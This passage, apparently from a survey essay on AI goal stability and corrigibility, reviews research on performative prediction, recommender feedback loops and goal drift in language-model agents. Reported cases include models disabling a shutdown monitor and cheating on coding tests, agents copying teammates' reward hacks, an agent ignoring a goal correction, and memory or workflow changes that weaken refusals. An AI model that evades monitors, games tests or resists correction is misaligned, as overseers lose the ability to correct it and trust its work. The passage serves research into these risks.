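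Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. The new goal then rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
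| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it has nothing to gain from changing what happens to its goal afterwards.

In one of Hudson's experiments, the grid had two shutdown tiles, only one of which was an official channel for corrections. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial tile and leave the official one working. Agents with the converted goal usually did so, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. Langlois and Everitt's learners had failed to make this distinction. Even with the converted goal, though, the designers still had to specify which channel was official.

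Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned that they could, and 1 percent of the time when the instructions described the converted goal. The converted goal made the models easier to correct but no less likely to cheat, which they still did about 90 percent of the time.

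The method discourages an agent from giving something up to block corrections, but not from blocking them when it would give up nothing. Hudson therefore advises designers to make disrupting the correction channels require at least a slight sacrifice. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect. For example, a chess agent with a converted goal might still order a refit that happened to disconnect the engineer's terminal.

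Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses that danger more directly. Nayebi proves that an agent maximizing the discounted sum of a single reward can't meet all of Soares's conditions in every problem of a certain class. Hudson's converted goal extends only one step ahead, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Nayebi's alternative has five utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The second would count against any refit that the agent expected to affect the switch. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, for instance if the people in charge fail to switch it off when they should.

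Not everyone thinks an agent should accept every correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and don't try to prevent such requests. It drops the ban on causing these requests, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

These are designs, and nobody knows whether ordinary training tends to produce agents that accept correction or agents that guard their goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that no result yet settles the question. It describes Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, and Joe Carlsmith's long study of the opposite possibility, which also leaves the question open. Some evidence suggests that the answer may depend on the goal. In *Characterizing When Language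 Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) made one language model choose between losing a goal and doing something harmful to keep it. The model leaned more towards harm when it rated the goal as more important, and more towards giving up the goal when it rated the harm as more severe. The two effects were additive, and together the ratings explained over half of the variation in choices the researchers had held back for testing.

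An agent can also become impossible to correct even if it guards nothing. After enough changes to itself, it may no longer be able to learn from what people tell it, which *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls "structural incorrigibility." Such an agent might walk over the user's tile every day and never change its settings.

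## From 2020: learners that change the data they learn from

Even if nobody touches the chess agent's instruction file, the agent adds to its archive every time it plays. If it opens most games with a gambit, the archive fills with gambits, and the nightly training program then fits the agent to games that reflect its own habits. The update channel here is ordinary learning, in which the agent's actions shape the data that later change the agent. Two papers from 2020 examine this loop. One covers when a learner will exploit it, and the other covers where it leads if the learner keeps retraining.

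### Making readers easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a program that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who reads the site or what they like so that readers become easier to predict. Krueger et al. use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. This excludes changes that would have happened anyway, such as snowfall that makes a crash-prediction program trained on summer data less accurate. The term also covers desirable changes, such as drivers braking in response to a collision alarm.

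A learner may not exploit such a shift even if doing so would improve its performance. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner does behave that way. When some readers are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive them away is present. A program that learns only from the current click will probably never discover this incentive. A program that developers select for its accuracy over a month might, although working out which articles drive people away could still be too hard for it.

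Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, with an incentive so simple that any learner it is revealed to should pursue it. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that number's error but removes the other's, for a total of about 1.25. The designers want each guess to match what the program expects the number to be, so a program that guesses above 0.5 to reduce its total error fails the test.

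The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains ½ now and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to improve its future circumstances, which the researchers meant to rule out.

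Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The experiments then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed, although the measure of performance was the same and each learner still optimized only for the present. Population-based training keeps the learners that are doing well, and some do well because their earlier behaviour made their present task easier.

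Cooperation persisted even when the outer process compared learners after every step, which is too often to reward patience. Krueger and colleagues suspect that correlation also plays a part, since an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and so tends to be in a better position. The same correlation can mislead a Q-learning agent with no outer process. If the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating twice and −½ for defecting twice, so cooperation can look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent went on cooperating most of the time, though only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to encourage cooperation.

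Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around several copies of the environment so that each one leaves before it can benefit from what it did there. This reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten that the outer process compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

In a larger simulation of news recommendation, context swapping did little to reduce shifts in readers' interests and in the makeup of the readership. Showing readers an article increases their interest in that type of article, and readers return more often if they like what they see at the top of the page, so some shift happens whatever the recommender does. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved readers' interests further and changed the readership faster. After a few hundred steps, one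 type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training produced extra shift only among those that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so the weaker ones may have been unable to exploit the shift. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping suits this environment badly because the readerships of the different copies diverge, and each copy comes to need different recommendations.

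Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that these learners are unlike those in current recommendation research. Their own simulated Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarize readers with early political recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. Both simulations assume that articles change readers, so they show how a learner would use that influence but not how much influence real recommenders have.

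Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner with no incentive to change its readers also has no incentive to keep them as they are. This limits how much hiding an incentive can help with goal stability. By the same reasoning, a chess agent that cares only about its current game has no reason to corrupt its archive or to look after it.

### Where retraining leads

A learner can change the data it later learns from without exploiting anything. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, a term philosophers use for utterances like "I apologize", which do something instead of describing it. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, its predictions change, which changes the defaults again.

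A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining then returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of the loop. One of their proofs contains a very simple case. Let θ be the model's only parameter, and suppose that using the model produces data with a mean of 1 + *e*θ, where *e* measures how strongly the model affects the data. Each retraining sets θ to the latest mean, which is the best choice under squared error. Starting from θ = 0, the results are:

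| Retraining | θ when *e* = 0.5 | θ when *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 13.1875 |

A stable value satisfies θ = 1 + *e*θ, so it is 1/(1 − *e*). When *e* is 0.5, the stable value is 2, and each retraining halves the distance to it. When *e* is 1.5, the stable value is −2. A learner that starts at exactly −2 stays there, but any other learner ends up one and a half times as far away after each retraining. When *e* is 1, no stable value exists, and θ rises by 1 with each retraining.

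The general condition has the same form. Let *e* now be the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Let *b* be the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss function changes as the data or the parameters change, and let *c* be the least curvature of the loss in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *eb*/*c*. Therefore, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if *e* is less than *c*/*b*. For squared error, *b* and *c* are equal, which is why the dividing line in the example is 1.

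They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is missing. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that sudden jumps like this arise whenever people act on a prediction only above some cut-off, as lenders often do. It also cites a recent proof that, once the condition fails, stable models can be computationally hard to find even where they exist.

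The two columns of the table show the same learner following the same rule with different values of *e*. Because *e* describes how the world responds, nobody could tell from the learner's code alone whether it will settle. Suppose that *e* would be 1.5 if the chess agent trained only on its own games, but that half its archive consists of other people's games, with a fixed mean of 1. The mean of the whole archive is then ½(1 + 1.5θ) + ½, or 1 + 0.75θ, and the agent's parameter settles at 4. If the agent deletes the other people's games to save space, its parameter grows without limit, even though the agent has not edited its code and the training program has worked as designed every night.

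A learner can also settle on a different parameter from the one it started with. A learner fitted to data from before anyone used its predictions would start at 1, and with *e* at 0.5 it would end at 2. An agent that wanted to keep its original parameter would have failed, even though the loop is stable.

A stable model may not be the best either. In another of the paper's examples, a program predicts a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a built-in bias of 0.1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, retraining settles on a parameter of 0.125, but the error is lowest at about 0.167, because the larger parameter makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A learner that searched for the lowest error would thus have the same incentive as the news recommender.

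*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the environment in the basic theory has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. Many real surroundings, including archives and the earthworms' soil, do have memory, so the effects of an old policy may persist after the agent has abandoned it. The survey also describes versions of the theory that include memory.

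### Are these changes of goal?

So far, the changing parameters have been predictions rather than goals. The bank wants to be repaid both before and after it revises its estimates. Everitt and colleagues would not even count the revision as a change of policy if the bank followed one fixed rule for learning from its records. A proof of performative stability therefore does not by itself show that any agent's goals are safe.

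It is less convincing when the learned parameters determine what a system tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers often repeat the process, retraining the reward model on answers from the latest language model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the language model then helps produce the standard by which it will be trained.

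Gauthier and colleagues distinguish two effects of a change in the language model's behaviour. The change affects the scores its answers get from the current reward model, and it affects what the reward model will become. Standard training ignores the second effect. They argue that training may then push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce its errors. They call the result alignment collapse. In their small experiments, it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

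Their remedy adds a correction to each answer's score. In its simplest form, the correction is −(*r* − *U*)*s*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *U* is the answer's true value and *s* measures how easily retraining changes the score. If an answer worth 5 gets a score of 8 and *s* is 0.5, the correction is −1.5, so the answer counts as 6.5. The correction in effect accounts in advance for honest feedback lowering the score of the language model's answer.

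Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with another program simulating the people who give feedback. A separate model judged the answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected version won 63 percent of its comparisons with the standard one. But it used the simulated people's true preferences, which developers would not have. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won only 55 percent.

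We can consistently describe the language model's goal as getting a high score from whatever reward model is in force, and say that this goal never changed. In the same way, we can say that an agent still wants to follow its instruction file after someone has rewritten the file. But these descriptions are little help in predicting what the agent will do next, because its behaviour can change while the described goal stays the same.

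### When people's preferences are in the loop

The correction works because the language model can't change the preferences of the people giving feedback. If it could, the same foresight would give it a reason to make people easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by treating a person's preferences as part of the state that an AI system can alter.

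In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. Over three steps, the rewards total 100, so a recommender that adds up users' reactions as they occur would learn to influence him. If developers instead measure Bob's preferences once and train the system to satisfy those, it may keep him from changing his mind when he otherwise would have. Retraining may not help, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

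Krueger and colleagues wanted some learners to optimize only for the present, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this removes some incentives to influence people. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead can account for users losing trust in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that in many cases it prevents the system from acting.

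Parts of this loop already exist outside simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes language models trained on the reactions of real users. In live tests, the training significantly increased positive feedback, but it also gave the models ways to game the measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers brought the preferences people expressed closer to what a learning algorithm assumed by showing them extra information, training them, or rewording the question. This changed how people reported their preferences without necessarily changing what they valued, but a reward model learns only from the reports.

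Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulate the whole loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. An image generator makes pictures of ten kinds of thing, simulated users select the ones they prefer, and the generator trains on the selection. The users' tastes then move slightly towards what the generator now produces. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. Wei and colleagues prove that any sufficiently distinctive item can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage.

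The users in these runs already wanted aeroplanes or cats, and they moved only 1 percent of the way towards the generator's output in each round. So the takeover mainly shows how a generator amplifies existing tastes, and only slightly how it changes them. Real users might change much faster or hardly at all.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the broader problem, in which an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of treating those preferences as fixed targets. Neither paper reports an experiment, but both identify a difficulty for an agent whose goal is to satisfy its users. It can't protect that goal by securing the disk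 that stores it, because what satisfies users depends partly on people the agent talks to every day.

Outside data can keep the loop stable. When Wei and colleagues drew 90 percent of each round's training images from a fixed, balanced set of photographs, the ten kinds of image stayed in nearly equal shares, whether the users had started with aeroplanes or cats. They also prove that the loop always leads to a single outcome if the share of fixed data is large enough. With the settings in these experiments, that guarantee would require the generator's own images to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The proof assumes the worst case, and 10 percent was low enough in practice.

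The choice of fixed data matters as well as the amount. In another test, the generator's own images made up 67 percent of the training data, but Wei and colleagues chose the rest to favour four kinds of image they wanted to preserve. After 20 rounds, each of the four still had a share of more than 8 percent. When the fixed data was balanced, all four had fallen below that level even when the generator's images made up only half the training data. Other people's games could serve as the fixed data in the chess agent's archive, so the agent should be more reluctant to delete those than its own.

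## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents that write their own memory, tools and workspaces

The chess agent is imaginary, but developers now build agents that work in a similar machine room. These agents run on language models, programs that read text and continue it. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and these usually stay fixed while the agent works. The agent's context, the text it reads before each step, keeps changing. It starts with a system prompt, in which a developer states the agent's goal. It may also include notes and code the agent wrote earlier, and messages from other agents.

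Such an agent can change its own future behaviour by saving a file. If a customer-service agent writes a note that refunds earn high ratings, it will read the note tomorrow and may start offering refunds, much as Otto acted on his notebook. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow (the steps it goes through to complete a task), any of which it may revise after a task based on feedback. By that definition, a new note changes the agent. Everitt and colleagues would treat the note as another observation and the policy as unchanged. Under either view, researchers can compare what the agent does with and without the note.

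### A new goal or a mistake?

Suppose an agent whose job is to reduce a portfolio's emissions buys shares in an oil company. Its goal may have changed to making a profit. Or it may still want lower emissions and have bought the shares because it read that the company is about to close its wells, or because it misread a table.

The simplest control is to run the agent again without the text that might have influenced it. But any extra text might make a model less careful, so *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no memory, with a neutral memory and with a biased memory. It defines drift as the additional harm caused by the biased memory compared with the neutral one. Every model drifted when researchers put biased memories directly into its context. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares pairs of runs to measure how a single memory affects the agent's next action and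 the eventual outcome.

These comparisons can show that a memory caused a change, but not whether the agent has a new goal or only made a mistake. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a mistake in which the agent acts on an older version of the facts even though the current ones are in its context. To rule out mistakes, researchers could point out the relevant fact and offer the agent an easy way to pursue its original goal. An agent that was only confused should take that option, unlike one with a new goal.

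### Memory, workflow and weights

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software repairs three times and distil strategies from its attempts. Then they asked it to write harmful code, with the strategies in its context. In a separate test, an optimising program called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, to make it better at coding problems. The same requests for harmful code gave these results:

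| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Attack succeeded, before | Attack succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The first agent wrote its own strategies, while AFlow chose the second agent's workflow. The new workflow generated three answers independently and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so its behaviour changed without any sign of a new goal.

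The memory result is harder to interpret. The strategies were about repairing software, and the agent may have treated a harmful request as one more repair. When the researchers told it to use its memories only for reference, its refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent. Testing the agent with a neutral memory of the same length would show whether the strategies weakened its refusals or any long text would have done so.

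Shao and colleagues also tested agents that change their own weights. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe after self-training, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. It may have lost the ability to recognise phishing sites, which would be an error, or it may still recognise them but no longer have the goal of avoiding them. Asking the agent whether a site was dangerous would help distinguish the two.

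The tests differ too much to show whether self-training or the external routes do more damage, but the external changes are easier to undo. If the weights are fixed, deleting the notes restores the original agent, apart from the effects of what it did in the meantime. A self-trained agent can be restored only if someone kept a copy of its old weights. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training. Still, an agent that checked every change to its weights but wrote notes freely would have missed the loss of refusals in the first row of the table.

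### Refunds and ratings

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They gave seven models records of past sales, service, medical and financial cases, including the feedback each action had received, and then a new case. Leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breaths. Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

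They also let an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B accumulate its own memories over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had begun to act as if refunds earned high ratings. The self-trained models, in contrast, had become less safe gradually.

This agent may still have the goal of serving customers well but be wrong about how to do it, or it may have come to want the ratings themselves. Records of refunds that earned high ratings but later drew objections from the company would help to distinguish the two. An agent that still wanted to serve the company should stop giving unjustified refunds after seeing such records.

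Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models with 40 prepared cases. In the service cases, ten models gave unsafe answers at least 90 percent of the time with the records, and almost never without them. In the sales cases, the same ten gave unsafe answers 40 to 80 percent of the time even without the records, so in those cases the records worsened an existing fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the records. The replication is not fully independent, because the two papers share three authors and use similar cases.

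An instruction meant to reduce the effect cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100 percent to zero but left them at 100 percent in service. Two other models did worse in sales with the instruction than without it.

### Tools that agents make or find

An agent may write a tool for one job and later use it for another where it is dangerous. In one of Shao and colleagues' 25 cases, an agent had to unpack an ordinary archive file, then a second one that might contain a malicious path. Across eight models, the second task went wrong 65.5 percent of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then later used it on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

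The agents made these tools themselves, but the failures look like ordinary mistakes. An agent that leaves postal codes in a medical file may still care about privacy. Liu and colleagues found failure rates of 24 to 56 percent in newer models, and a rate of zero before the agents could make tools. The earlier rate had to be zero, because they count a failure only when an agent reuses a stored tool. A better control would have the agent write new code for the second task. If that code left out the same check, storing the tool would not be the cause of the failure.

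Agents did worse with code they found elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects to make 371 samples, and the best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of them. Liu and colleagues got similar results with newer models, which failed to refuse 82 to 95 percent of the time. When they added a reminder to consider security, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate dropped from 86 to 3 percent, while Seed-OSS-36B's stayed at 89 percent. Claude could evidently recognise much of the danger when told to look for it. The same model had resisted every misleading memory, so the fact that an agent resists one part of its surroundings is poor evidence that it will resist another.

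### Pressure and the agent's own record

"Goal drift" usually means an agent moving away from the goal in its system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, while emails and news articles argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put into them under pressure. Shares of 80 and 60 percent would give a score of 0.2.

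When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. This suggests that many of the agents had kept the goal but read the first prompt as allowing them to also consider what investors and employees wanted. In these runs, all the pressure came from other people's messages.

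In a second test, the agents helped produce the record that might mislead them. The prompt told each agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, and then to return to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right new investments in all 240 runs, even after 64 trading periods of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 periods. When the researchers added pressure and asked the agents at the end what their goal was, in most runs GPT-4o mini named a goal that differed from its instructions. This is some of the study's best evidence that a goal changed, though a model's statement about its goal may just continue the pattern of the text before it.

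Agents failed to sell the shares they had bought for profit more often than they bought new shares of the wrong kind. The undisturbed runs began with an empty portfolio, so they did not test whether the models could sell such shares. Giving a fresh copy of the model the same shares but no trading history would test this. If the copy also kept the shares, the agents' failure to sell would probably be an error.

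Arike and colleagues also investigated why a long record causes drift. Replacing the profit phase with a single word fragment, repeated to the same length, mostly produced much less drift. Replacing the agent's past responses with random strings produced more drift. They take this as suggestive evidence that models imitate their own earlier behaviour. But an agent that imitates random strings can't use its trading tools, so a high drift score in this test may mean only that the agent has stopped functioning.

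### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models over 30 periods of the trading simulation under pressure, with a more explicit prompt, and found almost no drift. They then had GPT-4o mini, which did drift, manage the first 30 periods, and each newer model took over with that record in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

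The models that drifted had inherited a record they did not write. In their first run, without the record, they had kept the same goal under the same kind of pressure, so the record is the likely cause of the drift. But they all inherited the same record, and other records might have had less effect.

The drift score in this study makes some failures look more like a change of goal than they are. If *A* is the money in stocks that suit the goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't and *B* the total budget, the score is

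0.5 − 0.5(*A* − *M*)/*B*

Suppose an agent inherits $80 in the wrong stocks and receives $20 to invest. If it puts all the new money into the right stocks and sells nothing, its score is 0.5 − 0.5(20 − 80)/100, or 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. In a longer test in which the goal switched partway through, most newer models did roughly this. They recognised the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 reliably brought its score down to zero within ten periods.

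GPT-5 mini made some of these errors when the prompt did not specify that the available budget included shares already held, but performed perfectly when the prompt made this explicit. It had apparently misunderstood the instructions, so it would be misleading to say that its goal had drifted.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 periods, then changed the goal in their system prompts to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting. Qwen was ignoring a correction from the people in charge, though an observer who saw only the trades might have taken this for admirable goal stability. The messages in the second phase also contained arguments for profit, so the record may not have been the only reason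 Qwen kept to the old goal.

The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues ran a similar simulation of a hospital emergency room. Agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift.

### Comments in the code

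Coding agents read a lot of text that other people have left in their workspace. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models an instruction file with a rule that favoured one value over another, such as keeping full user records so that the data would be useful. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite, such as a warning that auditors had objected to unprotected personal data. Each condition had ten runs of 12 programming tasks.

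They tested each pair of values in both directions to see which value the model tends to prefer, and with and without the comments to see what the comments do. GPT-5 mini went from no violations to nearly constant ones when comments urged it to protect privacy against its instructions. When comments urged security over speed, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted little in the other direction, but Grok Code Fast 1 did drift away from privacy, and wrote in its messages that it was exporting records without anonymizing them.

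The researchers wrote the comments, so the agents had not caused the initial change. GPT-5 mini stopped acting on its assigned goal, but its preference for privacy and security from training may not have changed. It may also have been trying to follow the user's wishes, since a user who learned of the auditors' warning might well want to change the rule. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that the user had read the comments and still wanted the rule followed. If it then complied, it had probably been guessing at the user's wishes.

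The agents sometimes broke the rule without pressure when it favoured convenience. A second model checked the agents' violations for signs that they were deliberate and found none in these cases. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents had just failed to follow the instruction correctly.

### Copying a teammate

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents whose weights never change. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test could be passed only with a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass that test, and told them to report any task they could not complete. When agents built on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check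 had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, labelled either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was labelled as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was labelled as their own. An agent that guarded against its own past mistakes but trusted the record it shares with teammates would be guarding against the slightly weaker influence.

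The cheating looks deliberate, because Vaid counted only code written to fit the faulty test. But it doesn't clearly show a new goal, because the agents seem to have wanted their work accepted all along and learned from the record what would be accepted. With no example in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, against 4 of 68 when not told. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The agents also learned a method from the record, which may be why 59 of 172 cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had nearly always rejected. If the check also accepted honest reports of the faulty test, agents that only wanted acceptance would have no need to cheat.

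The cheating did not always persist. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 did on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

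Notes can also carry ideas that encourage their own spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments that begin by planting such an idea in one agent's system prompt. That agent persuades others through ordinary messages, and those agents then write files that preserve the idea after their contexts are cleared. This is closer to a change of goal, because the idea can redirect a whole group of agents. Deleting the files when the contexts are cleared would show whether the new goal depends on them. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

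### Agents that rewrite their principles

In OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, each agent can edit the "SOUL" file that holds its core instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents built on four models use Moltbook, a social network for such agents, for 48 hours. The agents started with different levels of wariness, and the researchers compared their initial and later states using 30 attacks with hidden instructions. They cautiously conclude that the interaction may not make agents less safe. This suggests that agents' resistance to attack can remain stable even when they can change both their memory and their core instructions, but an agent could take up a new goal while remaining just as hard to trick.

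*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) followed written principles for much longer. It simulates 100 farms, run by the model gpt-6-luna, that grow barley or hops, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and their own expansion. Each farm's only memory is its "constitution", a short list of principles. The simplest constitution told farms to return at least half their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Farms that started with it returned only 14 percent of their beer over 100 rounds.

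Other constitutions also required farms to influence their surroundings by refusing certain trades. Enforcers refused to trade with farms that did not promise to share, and norm enforcers also refused farms that were not selective about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers relaxed these rules when sharing in the population was low.

| Starting constitution | Share returned to humans | Beer returned | Successful trades |
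|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers returned a larger share than enforcers did, but hardly more beer in total, because they refused so many trades. Chassang explains their decline with a simple model in which norm enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other. In that model, they outgrow selfish farms only while they make up more than two-thirds of the population, and repeated changes to constitutions eventually push them below that level. Pragmatic enforcers do better because they give up less when outnumbered, though their sharing also declined over time.

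The written goals changed, but the agents were not the only cause. At the end of each round, every farm revised its own constitution, under instructions to preserve existing information. Before that, a quarter of farms had one of ten possible principles rewritten from scratch, based only on the latest round. Each principle therefore had a 2.5 percent chance per round of being overwritten, and about an 8 percent chance (0.975¹⁰⁰) of going 100 rounds without being overwritten this way. Forty farms also died each round, and farms that kept more beer for expansion were more likely to be copied to replace them.

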